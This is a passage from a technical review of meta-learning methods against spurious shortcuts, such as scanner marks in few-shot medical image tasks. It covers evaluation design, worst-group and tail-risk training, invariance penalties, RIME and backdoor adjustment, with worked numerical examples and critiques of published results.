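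Pairing narrows the confidence interval when there are few groups. If each of eight hospitals supplies both matched and neutral tasks, we can subtract one accuracy from the other within each hospital and calculate the interval from the eight differences. With a standard deviation of 6 points for each kind of task and a correlation of 0.7 between them, the interval is ±3.9 points. It would be ±6.4 points if the two kinds of task came from separate sets of eight hospitals, so only the paired design could distinguish a 5-point gap from zero. When Lafargue and colleagues compared methods on identical tasks, pairing gave a clear winner in 94 of 135 comparisons, up from 57 without it.

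The classes in a benchmark can have the same effect as hospitals. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, compared two learners that differed by 0.5 points over a large pool of classes. They then tested both on 20 classes drawn at random from the pool, the number of test classes in Mini-ImageNet. Even with 20,000 tasks per draw, the worse learner scored higher in 15% of draws from a pool of 120 classes and 20% of draws from a pool of 552. In a similar comparison on another benchmark, using 160 test classes instead of 20 reduced the share of reversals from 20% to zero.

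### How the test can mislead

**Reversed tasks may simply be harder.** *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, describes how to measure a drop caused by a shift as a "crucial but subtle" question, because the right comparison differs from one dataset to the next. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, provide a way to split up such a drop. Let P be the original data, Q the new data, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) the average loss on examples of type x in each. Then

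change in loss = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

where E is an average and S is a shared mix that favours types of example common in both datasets, with s(x) proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The first and last terms come from a different mix of examples. The middle one compares performance on the same mix.

Suppose x is severity, and 10% of patients in matched tasks have hard-to-read scans, because of mild disease or for another reason, compared with 50% in reversed tasks. The learner scores 80% on easy scans and 60% on hard ones in matched tasks, and 60% and 44% in reversed tasks, which gives the 78% and 52% in the table. With the shared mix of about 79% easy scans, it would score 75.9% in matched tasks and 56.7% in reversed tasks. So about 19 of the 26 points remain when the mix is the same, and the other 7 come from the larger share of hard scans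 in reversed tasks. The 19 points could still include the effects of differences other than severity.

**Groups differ in several ways.** In the two hospitals with screening vans, the mark is associated with being healthy, but the patients are probably also younger and the disease milder. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) similarly notes that performance drops at new centres reflect both reliance on a deliberately added shortcut and the ordinary difficulty of unfamiliar data. Resampling within each hospital avoids much of this problem, but not all of it. When Badgeley and colleagues matched patients on their symptoms, they also happened to equalise the fracture rates of the two most-used scanners. The fall in AUC from 0.76 to 0.67 could therefore be due to symptoms, scanners or both.

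**The test groups may have influenced the choice of model.** Suppose someone tries 20 equally good settings on the eight test hospitals and reports the best. If the settings' results correlate at 0.7 across hospitals, the winner's accuracy will look about 2 points too high on average. Choosing the model on a separate set of groups avoids this bias but may miss the best version. Setlur and colleagues saved versions of each learner during training and chose the one with the best accuracy on the validation classes. On the FC-100 benchmark, the chosen versions scored 0.7 to 1.2 points below the best available ones on the test classes, while the best versions of different methods often differed by less than 1.5 points.

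The type of test can also change which method looks best. Setlur and colleagues call a test in-distribution if its tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Most few-shot benchmarks are out-of-distribution because they test on new classes. The table compares three methods on Mini-ImageNet and on shoe images, where each task is to decide whether a shoe has a particular pair of attributes. The last two methods fit a classifier to the embedded support set.

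| Method | Shoes, in-distribution (50 training tasks) | Mini-ImageNet, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| Ridge regression | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| Support vector machine | 74.1% | 77.7% |

The order is reversed. The two columns use different images, but Setlur and colleagues also found that rankings changed within Mini-ImageNet when they tested the learners on new images of the training classes. Rankings can also differ between out-of-distribution tests. On shoe tasks with new attributes, prototypical networks came first again.

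None of these tests deliberately changed a nuisance correlation, so the changes in rank aren't evidence of shortcuts. But the changes do mean that a method's rank on matched tasks is a poor predictor of its rank on reversed ones. Anyone comparing remedies should report results on all three kinds of task and decide in advance which kind matters most for the intended use.

**The list may be incomplete.** *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attempt to remove known confounders from X-rays of COVID-19 and other pneumonia by avoiding large age differences and low-resolution images, and by cropping the pictures to the lungs. The models still learned to use traces of the data source, and the researchers could only guess what those traces were. Balancing the obvious variables can also be falsely reassuring. If Badgeley and colleagues had matched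 only on age and sex, their fracture model would have appeared sound, with an AUC of 0.76.

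## Changing which training tasks are seen and how they are weighted

The simplest remedies for a shared shortcut change how much each training task counts, how often it appears, or which examples it contains, without modifying the network. They all require some data for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Average and worst-group objectives

Take the two task groups from the earlier Bayesian example. A rule that always follows the nuisance is right 90% of the time in group A and 10% in group B, while a rule that follows the core feature is right 80% of the time in both. If a share q of the training tasks comes from A, the shortcut's average accuracy is

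0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

This exceeds 0.8 when q exceeds 0.875, so average training favours the shortcut once A supplies more than 87.5% of the tasks. If a shortcut has accuracies a and b in the two groups and a core rule has accuracy c in both, the threshold is (c − b)/(a − b). In the ten-hospital example, the core rule was right only 70% of the time, which lowers the threshold to 75%. Eight hospitals out of ten, or 80%, exceeds it.

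A worst-group objective scores each rule by its accuracy in its worst group, which is 10% for the shortcut and 80% for the core rule. It therefore favours the core rule however rare group B is, as long as some training tasks come from B. However, the core rule can have lower average accuracy. When 95% of tasks come from group A, it averages 80%, compared with 86% for the shortcut.

A few-shot learner can also adapt, and for an ideal Bayesian learner, reweighting the groups changes the prior. Suppose group A supplies 95% of the tasks and group B supplies the rest. With one support example, weighting the groups equally in training raises accuracy on B from 73% to 82% and lowers accuracy on A from 89% to 82%. With five examples, accuracy on B is about 89% under either weighting, because the learner can identify the group from the support set. Reweighting matters most when support sets are tiny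 or exceptions are very rare.

With shuffled labels, the extra weight would have to go to neutral groups, because reversed ones do not discourage the shortcut.

### Task-robust MAML

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, apply the worst-group objective to MAML. Their method, TR-MAML, solves

min over θ, max over p: Σ_g p_g F_g(θ)

where F_g is the average query loss after adaptation on tasks from group g, and the weights p_g are non-negative and sum to 1. (They call the groups "tasks" and the individual tasks "task instances".) The maximum over p puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

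In practice, the weights change gradually. At each step, the algorithm draws a few groups with equal probability and one task from each. It updates θ using the losses multiplied by the group weights, then raises each sampled group's weight in proportion to its loss and adjusts all the weights so that they sum to 1 again. A group whose loss stays higher than the others' keeps gaining weight. For example, suppose two groups have weights of 0.5, losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and a step size of 0.1. Their weights rise to 0.52 and 0.60, and subtracting 0.06 from each gives 0.46 and 0.54.

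Collins and colleagues first tested this on sine waves. Of the 100 training groups, 95 had small amplitudes, which are easy to fit, and five had large ones. The test covered the whole range of amplitudes. With five support examples, TR-MAML reduced the mean squared error on the worst test group from 3.89 to 2.82 but raised the average error slightly, from 1.02 to 1.09.

The second test of TR-MAML used Omniglot, with each alphabet as a group. In 20-way one-shot tasks, accuracy on the worst training alphabet rose from 33.9% with MAML to 82.4% with TR-MAML. On 20 new alphabets, the worst accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.4% and the average from 67.6% to 74.3%. Some of this gain may come from sampling alone. MAML drew alphabets in proportion to the number of tasks they could form, and an alphabet of 40 characters can form about 2.6 million times as many 20-way tasks as one of 25. TR-MAML drew alphabets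 uniformly, so even without its adaptive weights it would have trained on far more tasks from small alphabets than MAML did.

Neither test included a planted confounder. The groups were rare or hard, and the new alphabets were simply unfamiliar.

Collins and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss for a new group whose tasks are a mixture of tasks from the training groups. The bound would cover a hospital network with a different proportion of matched and reversed hospitals, but not a reversed hospital if every training hospital were matched. It also would not cover a neutral hospital if the training set had only matched and reversed ones, because a mixture of the two contains some tasks of each kind but none in which the mark is uninformative.

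### Training on the worst share of tasks

Concentrating on a single worst group can be too cautious. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, instead minimise the average loss over the worst 1 − α of tasks, a quantity called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary average training, and values close to 1 approach worst-case training. The objective is

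min over θ and ξ: ξ + E[max(ℓ − ξ, 0)] / (1 − α)

where ℓ is a task's query loss after adaptation and the best ξ is the loss that separates the worst tasks from the rest. Their algorithm, DR-MAML, adapts to every task in a batch, estimates ξ from the batch's losses, and updates the starting point using only the tasks at or above it. With five tasks and α = 0.4, it keeps the worst three. It doesn't need to know which group a task came from.

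The choice of α determines whether this would remove a shortcut. Suppose B supplies 5% of the tasks and every task has exactly its group's error rate. If the learner follows the nuisance, the B tasks have the highest losses, so they make up 5%/(1 − α) of the worst tasks. The core rule has the lower tail loss only when that share is above 12.5%, so the tail must contain less than 40% of all tasks. Wang and colleagues used the worst 30% for regression and the worst half for images. In this example, the core rule has the lower loss over the worst 30%, but the shortcut still has the lower loss over the worst half, where its average error is 18%, compared with 20% for the core rule.

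On the sine waves, DR-MAML had an average error of 0.89 with five support examples, better than both MAML and TR-MAML. Its worst error was 2.91, close to TR-MAML's original 2.82. (Wang and colleagues print the latter as 2.28, which looks like a transposition.)

*Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) improves the estimate of ξ by smoothing the distribution of losses in the batch. The table compares this version, DR-MAML+, with the others on five-way one-shot tasks from Mini-ImageNet. The version labeled "Group DRO" weights every task by the exponential of its loss instead of discarding the easier ones.

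| Method | Training groups, average | Training groups, worst | New groups, average | New groups, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 70.1% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 44.7% |
| TR-MAML | 63.2% | 60.7% | 48.5% | 45.9% |
| Group DRO | 67.0% | 56.6% | 49.1% | 46.6% |
| DR-MAML | 70.2% | 63.4% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| DR-MAML+ | 70.4% | 63.8% | 49.9% | 47.2% |

DR-MAML+ gained 15.8 points over MAML on the worst training group but only 2.5 on the worst new group. The benefit went mostly to the groups that were reweighted in training, which suggests the method may help less at a hospital with a new policy. The ranking of methods also depends on the benchmark. On the worst new alphabet in Omniglot's 20-way tasks, DR-MAML scored 51.0%, compared with 58.4% for TR-MAML.

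### Predicting which tasks are hard

Discarding the easier tasks wastes computation, because their losses can be measured only after the learner has adapted to them. Half of these evaluations produce no update when α is 0.5, and nine in ten produce none when α is 0.9. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trains a small second network to predict a task's loss from a description of the task, such as the amplitude and phase of a sine wave. It then selects tasks whose predicted loss is high or uncertain. *Fast and Robust* (2025) adds a preference for variety, so that a batch doesn't consist of near-copies of one hard task. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) uses the tail objective itself to train models that infer how a physical system behaves.

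The newest version addresses a timing error. Existing predictors learn from losses measured before the latest update, but the learner has changed by the time it trains on the chosen tasks. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, train a transformer to predict the next step's losses from the most recent batch. On a simulated walking robot, the average return over the worst tenth of tasks rose from −27.9 with the original predictor to −1.5. They also used the method to choose arithmetic puzzles for training a four-billion-parameter language model, aiming for a success rate of about half instead of picking the hardest puzzles. Accuracy on the harder puzzles was 55.7%, compared with 51.1% when the training puzzles were chosen uniformly.

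These methods find hard tasks faster, and their published tests also use hard or shifted tasks, without a planted confounder. For the hospital tasks, the predictor could distinguish matched tasks from reversed ones only if the description it received identified the hospital or its scanning policy. A description such as "pneumonia, five scans per class" would be the same for both.

### Hard tasks and confounded tasks

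Training cannot fix every cause of high loss. Suppose a third group has unreliable labels, so that the core rule is right only 55% of the time there, and a second rule is right 56% of the time in this group and 60% in A and B. The second rule is better under the worst-group objective, even though it is 20 points less accurate than the core rule in both A and B and only one point more accurate in the noisy group. Tail-risk training has the same weakness if noisy tasks fill the tail. Wang, Xiao and colleagues treat resistance to label noise as a separate kind of robustness. One possible correction is to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss a model could reach on that group, but this minimum is hard to estimate when the group has little data.

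The opposite problem occurs when the confounded groups don't look hard. The network described earlier, which memorises which way the mark points at each training hospital, is right 90% of the time at all of them, while the core rule is right only 80% of the time. Training on either the average or the worst-group objective would therefore favour that network, but at a new hospital it would have no memorised direction to use. Holding out whole hospitals when choosing between trained models would expose this failure, whereas reweighting the training hospitals would not.

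### Penalising disagreement between tasks

Invariant meta-learning looks at the direction in which each task pushes the network as well as at how large its loss is. Jiang, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Meta Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, motivate it with dogs that appear on grass in training and in water or on a street at test time. The outer loop adapts the network to one task, evaluates it on others, and adds a penalty

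λ · trace(Var(∇L))

where ∇L is a task's outer-loop gradient and the trace adds up the variance of its components across tasks. The penalty is zero only if all the tasks have gradients of the same size and direction. (The published update subtracts this variance directly from the parameters. It presumably should subtract the variance's gradient.)

The two-feature example shows why this might help when labels are fixed. Suppose each feature is 1 or −1, the model is a logistic classifier, and both weights start at zero. The gradient for the core weight is −0.3 in both A and B, so a training step on either group increases that weight by the same amount. The gradient for the nuisance weight is −0.4 in A and +0.4 in B. With equal numbers of tasks from each group, the gradient variance is 0 for the core weight and 0.16 for the nuisance weight. A network can reduce the variance for the nuisance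 weight by weakening the nuisance signal in its embedding. Halving the signal reduces the variance to 0.04.

The penalty is weaker when exceptions are rare. The nuisance variance is only about 0.03 if 95% of tasks come from A, and zero if all of them do. With shuffled labels, attending to the mark helps in both matched and reversed hospitals, so their gradients need not conflict over it.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on ordinary few-shot benchmarks and on transfer between them, neither of which isolates a nuisance correlation. After training on Mini-ImageNet, the method scored 57.3% on five-way five-shot bird tasks, compared with 54.4% for prototypical networks and 53.0% for MAML. It beat the best alternative by 2.6 to 3.0 points in the three five-shot transfer tests and by 1.1 to 2.0 points within a single dataset.

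These gains are hard to attribute to the penalty because the reported comparisons don't include the same method with the penalty switched off, and evaluating an adapted network on other tasks is itself a change from MAML. Some baselines also look weak. Baseline++ scored 41.2% on five-shot Mini-ImageNet, far below the 71.1% in the FewSTAB experiments, and a smaller network seems unlikely to explain all of that difference.

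### Building tasks that break the correlation

Instead of searching for tasks in which the shortcut fails, researchers can construct them. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*, turn the idea behind their FewSTAB benchmark into a training method called SPUME. SPUME takes its attributes from image captions, as FewSTAB does, and scores how much the current classifier depends on attribute a when recognising class y:

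score = tanh |log(accuracy on images of y with a / accuracy on images of y without a)|

If the classifier recognises 90% of landbirds in images with trees and 45% of those in images without, the score is 0.6. If the two accuracies are equal, it is 0.

For each class in a training task, SPUME draws two attributes, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be drawn. The class's support images have only the first of these attributes, and its query images have only the second. In one task, the landbird support images had captions containing "horse" and showed land backgrounds, while the landbird query images had captions containing "ocean". The correlations between class and background differ between the support and query sets but need not be exact opposites, because the landbirds' query background doesn't have to match the waterbirds' support background. SPUME then classifies the query images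 by comparing them with class averages, as a prototypical network does.

This method did face a planted confounder. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with most birds on the matching background. The results below are for the worst combination of bird and background:

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.4% |
| Ordinary training with a cosine-similarity classifier | 75.5% |
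| Meta-learning on random tasks | 78.7% |
| SPUME with BLIP captions | 85.7% |

Changing the classifier accounts for 9.1 points of the gain, and choosing tasks by attribute adds 7.0 points over random tasks. The score matters little, since giving every attribute the same score still produced 85.1%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.7% with ordinary training to 86.0%.

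SPUME, however, trains one classifier for a fixed set of classes. At test time, it computes the class averages from the whole training set and never adapts to a new task. The experiments therefore don't show whether a few-shot learner trained this way would ignore a scanner mark when given five scans of an unfamiliar disease.

The construction should still be useful for a few-shot learner, judging by the earlier two-feature example with shuffled labels. There, giving the nuisance the larger weight gained 7 points on matched tasks but lost 37 when the support set was matched and the query set reversed. If a share s of training tasks has this mismatch and the rest are matched, the larger core weight has the better average when

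37s > 7(1 − s)

or when s is above about 16%, compared with the 44% needed for neutral tasks. Mismatched tasks also don't require a reversed hospital. A matched hospital can supply the queries from its few unmarked diseased scans and marked healthy ones, unless the correlation is perfect and there are none.

Too many exact reversals could teach a flexible learner the new shortcut of picking whichever class the mark did not accompany in the support set. Varying the attributes, as SPUME does, makes this shortcut less useful.

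### Using newly labelled counterexamples

When the existing data contain few exceptions to the shortcut, labelling more images can supply them. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next, often those for which the model's predictions are least certain. The newly labelled examples are usually added to the training set, where they have little influence. A batch of 100 added to 4,500 existing examples makes up about 2% of the total, and a large network can memorise it while still using the shortcut for everything else.

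Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, instead use each new batch like a query set. The model takes a gradient step on the older data, and training then adjusts the starting point so that this step also works on the new batch. After n batches, the objective is

L_n(θ) = L(θ; D₀) + Σᵢ L(θ − η ∇L_{i−1}(θ); Dᵢ), for i = 1 to n

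where D₀ is the original labelled set, Dᵢ is the i-th new batch and η is a step size. The method is cumulative because each inner step uses the whole objective from the previous round, L_{i−1}. For a single batch, a first-order approximation of the new term is

L(θ; D₁) − η ∇L(θ; D₁) · ∇L(θ; D₀)

The second part rewards parameters for which the old and new data update the network in similar directions. Invariant meta-learning has a similar aim, but this part compares ordinary data with examples chosen for being informative.

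Chew and Wang started with 4,500 labelled examples and added five batches of 100. They measured accuracy on minority groups, the examples that contradict the spurious correlation. The method outperformed simply adding the new labels to the training set by up to 29.9 points on Waterbirds, 27.8 on Dominoes (handwritten digits paired with photographs) and 24.0 on CivilComments (online comments).

These gains depended on finding counterexamples. On Dominoes, random selection produced batches with 3.6% minority-group examples, while the best selection method reached 54.4%. In a separate test, the method's advantage grew with the minority share of each batch. The main comparison doesn't include ordinary training with extra weight on the new examples, so some of the benefit might not require meta-learning.

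Like SPUME, this method produces one classifier for a fixed set of classes. The inner step adapts the classifier to the accumulated training data, and there is no support set from a new task at test time. To adapt the method for hospitals, researchers would have to ask radiologists to label unmarked diseased scans and marked healthy scans from several hospitals, then test the trained learner on new diseases at a hospital that supplied none of those scans.

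## Removing nuisance features from the representation

Changing the training tasks makes a nuisance feature less useful to a learner, but the feature may remain in the learner's embedding. Other methods try to remove it from the embedding. They identify what to remove by using a record of the nuisance, dividing up a pretrained network, or looking for what images of the same class have in common.

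### RIME: reweighting and an information penalty

RIME (Robustly Informed Meta Learning), the method that McConnell proposes, requires a record of the nuisance. It assumes this causal graph:

```
task T ─────────> label Y ────────────────> input X
task T ───────────────────────────────────> input X
label Y ──[environment e]──> nuisance Z ──> input X
```

In the hospital tasks, T is the disease, Y is whether the patient has it, Z is the scanner mark and e is the hospital. Only the relation marked with e changes between environments.

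RIME first gives each training example the weight p(y)/p(y | z). In the earlier example of a hospital where 900 of 1,000 diseased scans and 100 of 1,000 healthy ones carry the mark, a marked diseased scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and an unmarked one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The marked and unmarked diseased scans then each have a total weight of 500, so the mark no longer predicts disease. But the unequal weights reduce precision. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 diseased scans are now equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones. If the hospital had no unmarked diseased scans, reweighting could not correct the imbalance.

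After reweighting, a network can still use the nuisance Z. The input X depends on both the label Y and Z, so the network can estimate Z from X and use that estimate to interpret the other features. For example, if portable scanners make lung shadows look denser, the network can discount dense shadows when it recognises a portable scan. This correction is only as accurate as the estimate of Z, which depends on the mix of scans in training.

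McConnell's synthetic data, adapted from Puli and colleagues, have this structure. The label y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and

z centres on e(2y − 1)

x₁ centres on 3y − z, with variance 9

x₂ centres on 3y + z, with variance 0.01

The learner receives only x₁ and x₂. In training, e is 0.5, so z is higher when y is 1. In testing, e is −0.9, so z is lower when y is 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ centres on 6y because z cancels, but it contains all the noise in x₁. Because x₂ is much less noisy, the learner may use it as a shortcut.

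The accuracies of simple linear rules, given below, show how much removing nuisance features could help. They follow from the formulas if z has a variance of 1, which McConnell doesn't specify. The last column covers a stronger reversal that the experiments did not include.

| Rule | e = 0.5 (training) | e = −0.9 (test) | e = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares fit to the training data | 99% | 84% | 50% |
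| Least-squares fit after reweighting | 98% | 86% | 60% |
| x₁ + x₂ | 84% | 84% | 84% |

In the test environment, the sum is no more accurate than the ordinary fit, although it makes fewer confident errors. Its main advantage is that its accuracy stays the same however strong the reversal is, but it is 15 points less accurate than the ordinary fit in the training environment.

A designer won't usually know that a combination like x₁ + x₂ exists, so RIME has to learn one. It passes the input through a network r and minimises

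prediction loss + β · KL + λ · I[k, y, r(x); z]

where I is the mutual information in the reweighted data and k is any extra knowledge about the task. The KL term is standard for neural processes, and keeps the network's summary of a task from a few examples close to its summary from many.

The penalty enforces two conditions. The first is that once r(x) is known, the nuisance z should add no information about y, so the predictor doesn't need z. This alone would allow r(x) = z, because z adds nothing once z is known. The second condition is therefore that r(x) must contain no information about z. A second network, the critic, estimates the information by learning to distinguish real combinations of these variables from ones with z shuffled. McConnell updates the critic eight times for every update of the predictor.

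### What the RIME experiments found

McConnell reports losses as cross-entropy, but many are negative, and the cross-entropy of a yes-or-no label can't be negative. The reported losses are therefore useful only for comparison with each other, where lower is better.

In the first experiment, all the tasks were the same. An ordinary neural process had a loss of −122 in the training environment and 126 in the test environment. RIME's training loss was much worse, at about −0.9, but McConnell reports that in the test environment it did far better than the ordinary neural process and as well as a version that used the sum x₁ + x₂ directly.

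The second experiment added a task-specific offset b, between −2 and 2, to both inputs. Some versions of the learner received b as extra knowledge.

| Learner | Training environment, 3 examples | Test environment, 3 examples | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural process | −64.8 | 205 | 162 | 143 |
| Neural process, given b | −104 | 288 | 154 | 105 |
| RIME | 32.1 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| RIME, given b | 20.7 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
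| RIME, given b, which the critic also sees | 16.9 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| Sum x₁ + x₂, without b | 33.4 | 32.9 | 33.0 | 32.9 |

Without RIME's correction, knowing the offset b made the loss in the test environment much higher with three support examples. McConnell attributes this to the learner subtracting the offset and estimating z more precisely, which strengthens the shortcut. With five examples the loss was still higher, at 216 compared with 194, but in these data knowing b helped from ten examples on.

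RIME can have the same problem in a milder form. Its learned representation kept traces of z, and giving b to the predictor but not the critic raised the test loss from 43.8 to 51.5. Giving b to both lowered the loss to 40.8.

RIME does about as well with 3 support examples as with 100. McConnell therefore describes it as more sample-efficient, but this result can also mean that the learner gains nothing from its support set. The support set should help a learner that doesn't know the offset b, because it contains evidence about b. For an ideal learner using the sum, knowing b would raise accuracy from about 78% to 84%. Yet the loss stayed at about 33 for the version that used the sum and at about 44 for RIME. Both versions may have removed the shortcut without learning to adapt to the offset.

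### When RIME's assumptions fail

RIME requires the value of z for every training example, though not at test time, so it can't protect against a nuisance that nobody recorded. For the hospital tasks, someone would have to record which scans came from the portable scanner. The penalty covers all the information about that variable, so it should also remove the scanner's less visible traces, which painting out the corner mark would miss.

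The assumption that tasks and environments are independent is harder to satisfy. McConnell relies on it to estimate one set of weights for all tasks, which works only if the nuisance relates to the label in the same way in each task. This condition fails when each task group has its own confounder.

In the ten-hospital example, 74% of diseased scans carry the mark overall. The pooled weights are 0.5/0.74 = 0.68 for scans that fit the majority pattern and 0.5/0.26 = 1.92 for the others. In the eight majority hospitals, these weights reduce the marked share of diseased scans from 90% to 76%, which leaves most of the correlation in place. In the two reversed hospitals, the share falls from 10% to 4%, so the correlation becomes stronger. If five hospitals followed each policy, the pooled correlation would be zero, and reweighting would change nothing.

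Separate weights for each hospital would fix this if every hospital has some scans of each kind, but other problems could remain. If doctors use the portable scanner more for pneumonia than for other diseases, the disease label itself helps predict the mark, and the penalty cannot reach zero whatever the network learns. If they use it for the sickest patients, removing all information about the scanner also removes some information about severity, including real lung signs.

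All the evidence for RIME comes from inputs of two numbers each. McConnell notes that neural processes often underfit and may not suit complex or noisy data, and suggests trying real-world data next.

### Interventional few-shot learning

Many few-shot systems start with a network that has been through ordinary training on a large image collection. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, treat the knowledge in this pretrained network as a confounder. In their causal graph, it shapes the features X that the network extracts from an image. It also shapes C, a description of those features in terms of concepts the network already knows, and C in turn influences the predicted label Y:

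```
pretrained knowledge D ──> features X ──> label Y
pretrained knowledge D ──> concepts C ──> label Y
                           features X ──> concepts C
```

If the dogs in a support set mostly stand on yellow grass and the lions on green grass, a network that already recognises grass and its colour will separate the two classes by colour and call a lion on yellow grass a dog. Yue and colleagues found that replacing a 10-layer network with a larger one improved fine-tuning on average but worsened it for queries unlike the support set. A meta-learner, however, did better with the larger network even on those queries. They suggest that sampling many random training tasks already corrects for some of the confounding. Such sampling would not correct for a correlation present in all the tasks.

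Their remedy is backdoor adjustment, which estimates a causal effect by averaging over the values of a confounder:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_d P(Y | x, d, g(x, d)) P(d)

Here g(x, d) is the description of x under the knowledge d. Since there is only one pretrained network, Yue and colleagues use parts of it as the values of d:

- **Feature-wise adjustment** divides the network's output into equal groups, such as eight groups of 64 features. It makes a prediction from each group and averages the predictions.
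- **Class-wise adjustment** uses the pretraining classes. It multiplies each class's average features by the probability that the image belongs to that class, averages the results, and gives the classifier this average alongside the image's own features.

The version that they recommend combines the two.

The eight groups of features come from one network and reflect the same training, so they are not different values of the confounder in the usual sense. A real adjustment would compare networks with different prior knowledge. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) rejects backdoor adjustment for its own problem because pretraining datasets are often too large to access and divide up. Averaging over the groups limits the scanner mark's influence if only one group responds to it, but preserves the shortcut if all eight do.

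Yue and colleagues tested the method on ordinary benchmarks and found gains for every learner. Zhang and colleagues later added it to four of the same learners on MetaCoCo, whose images come with context labels. The table compares the gains on Mini-ImageNet with the accuracies before and after on MetaCoCo, both with 10-layer networks. (MTL rescales the layers of a pretrained network for new tasks, and matching networks compare queries with individual support examples. SIB learns how to update a classifier, and the table shows the version of it with the smaller gains on Mini-ImageNet.)

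| Learner | Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | MetaCoCo, 1-shot | MetaCoCo, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | +2.77 | +5.52 | 44.09 → 43.42 | 53.98 → 55.00 |
| MTL | +2.68 | +2.38 | 43.80 → 43.42 | 57.18 → 56.90 |
| Matching networks | +1.59 | +1.52 | 43.72 → 44.11 | 56.12 → 55.86 |
| SIB | +1.75 | +1.44 | 48.43 → 47.97 | 58.53 → 58.41 |

Zhang and colleagues report a "substantial decrease" in performance on MetaCoCo. If they mean that adding the method lowered accuracy, their results don't support the phrase. Six of the eight accuracies fell, but by at most 0.67 points, and each has an interval of about ±0.5. For one-shot MAML, the interval was 43.57–44.61 before and 42.91–43.93 after, so the two overlap. Only five-shot MAML has intervals that don't overlap, but its accuracy rose, and the intervals are only 0.06 points apart.

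They may instead mean that the method scores much lower on MetaCoCo than on Mini-ImageNet. Learners without the method also score much lower on MetaCoCo, and harder images could explain much of the difference. The fairest conclusion is that the gains on Mini-ImageNet disappeared on MetaCoCo, where the average change was −0.3 points with one shot and +0.1 with five. These averages don't separate tasks in which support and query images share contexts from tasks in which they don't, so they can't show whether the method made learners less dependent on context.

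A weak baseline could also explain the gains in the original results. The largest gain in the table took MAML from 70.85% to 76.37%, but a plain linear classifier on the same frozen network scored 76.38%. MAML's initial score may be low because Yue and colleagues froze the pretrained network and let MAML adapt only a few layers on top.

The method also helped at every level of similarity between query and support set. Averaging several predictions could explain this, since it can help on any image, whereas a correction for misleading context should help most when the context misleads. Yue and colleagues measured what share of the pixels that most influenced a prediction lay inside the object's bounding box. For MAML with five shots, this share rose only from 29.43% to 30.06%, within the margin of error, while accuracy rose by more than five points.

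*Disentangle and Remerge* (2022) applies backdoor adjustment to few-shot object detection. It adjusts for general knowledge of how to distinguish objects from background, on the grounds that a pretrained model's full knowledge can't be measured.

### COSOC: cropping out the background

Luo and colleagues object that interventional few-shot learning works as a black box, which can't show which prior knowledge is harmful. They target one kind, the image background. The hand-cropped images described earlier let them measure its effect before they tried to remove it automatically. They used 100 images from each of 27 training classes and 40 from each of the 20 test classes. These are the accuracies on five-way five-shot tasks:

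| Learner | Training images | Full test images | Cropped test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier | Full | 62.7% | 66.8% |
| Cosine classifier | Cropped | 60.9% | 68.7% |
| Cosine classifier | Half of each | 62.9% | 69.0% |
| Prototypical networks | Full | 52.7% | 56.8% |
| Prototypical networks | Cropped | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| Prototypical networks | Half of each | 59.2% | 65.0% |

Cropping the test images helped every learner by 4 to 8 points. On cropped test images, also cropping the training images added 1.9 points for the cosine classifier and 4.4 for prototypical networks. The gain from cropping the training images is better evidence of a learned shortcut, because both versions of each learner are tested on the same images. Cropping a test image also makes the object larger in the frame, which could help even a learner that had never used the background.

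Training on a mix of full and cropped images worked best. For prototypical networks, it beat training on either kind alone by about 6 points on full test images and 4 on cropped ones. Training on crops alone removes more background, so background removal can't fully explain the gain. Luo and colleagues found that the mixture also reduced overfitting, and speculate that some background adds useful noise to training.

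Cropping by hand is slow, so their method, COSOC, looks for the object automatically. Before training, it processes each class in four steps:

1. A network learns features by matching different crops of the same image and telling them apart from images of other classes.
2. The algorithm takes 30 random crops of every image and clusters their features.
3. It discards any cluster that appears in fewer than half of the class's images, on the assumption that it is background.
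4. It scores each crop by its closeness to the nearest remaining cluster and keeps the best three per image.

The few-shot learner then trains on a mixture of these crops and the full images, with high-scoring crops more likely to appear.

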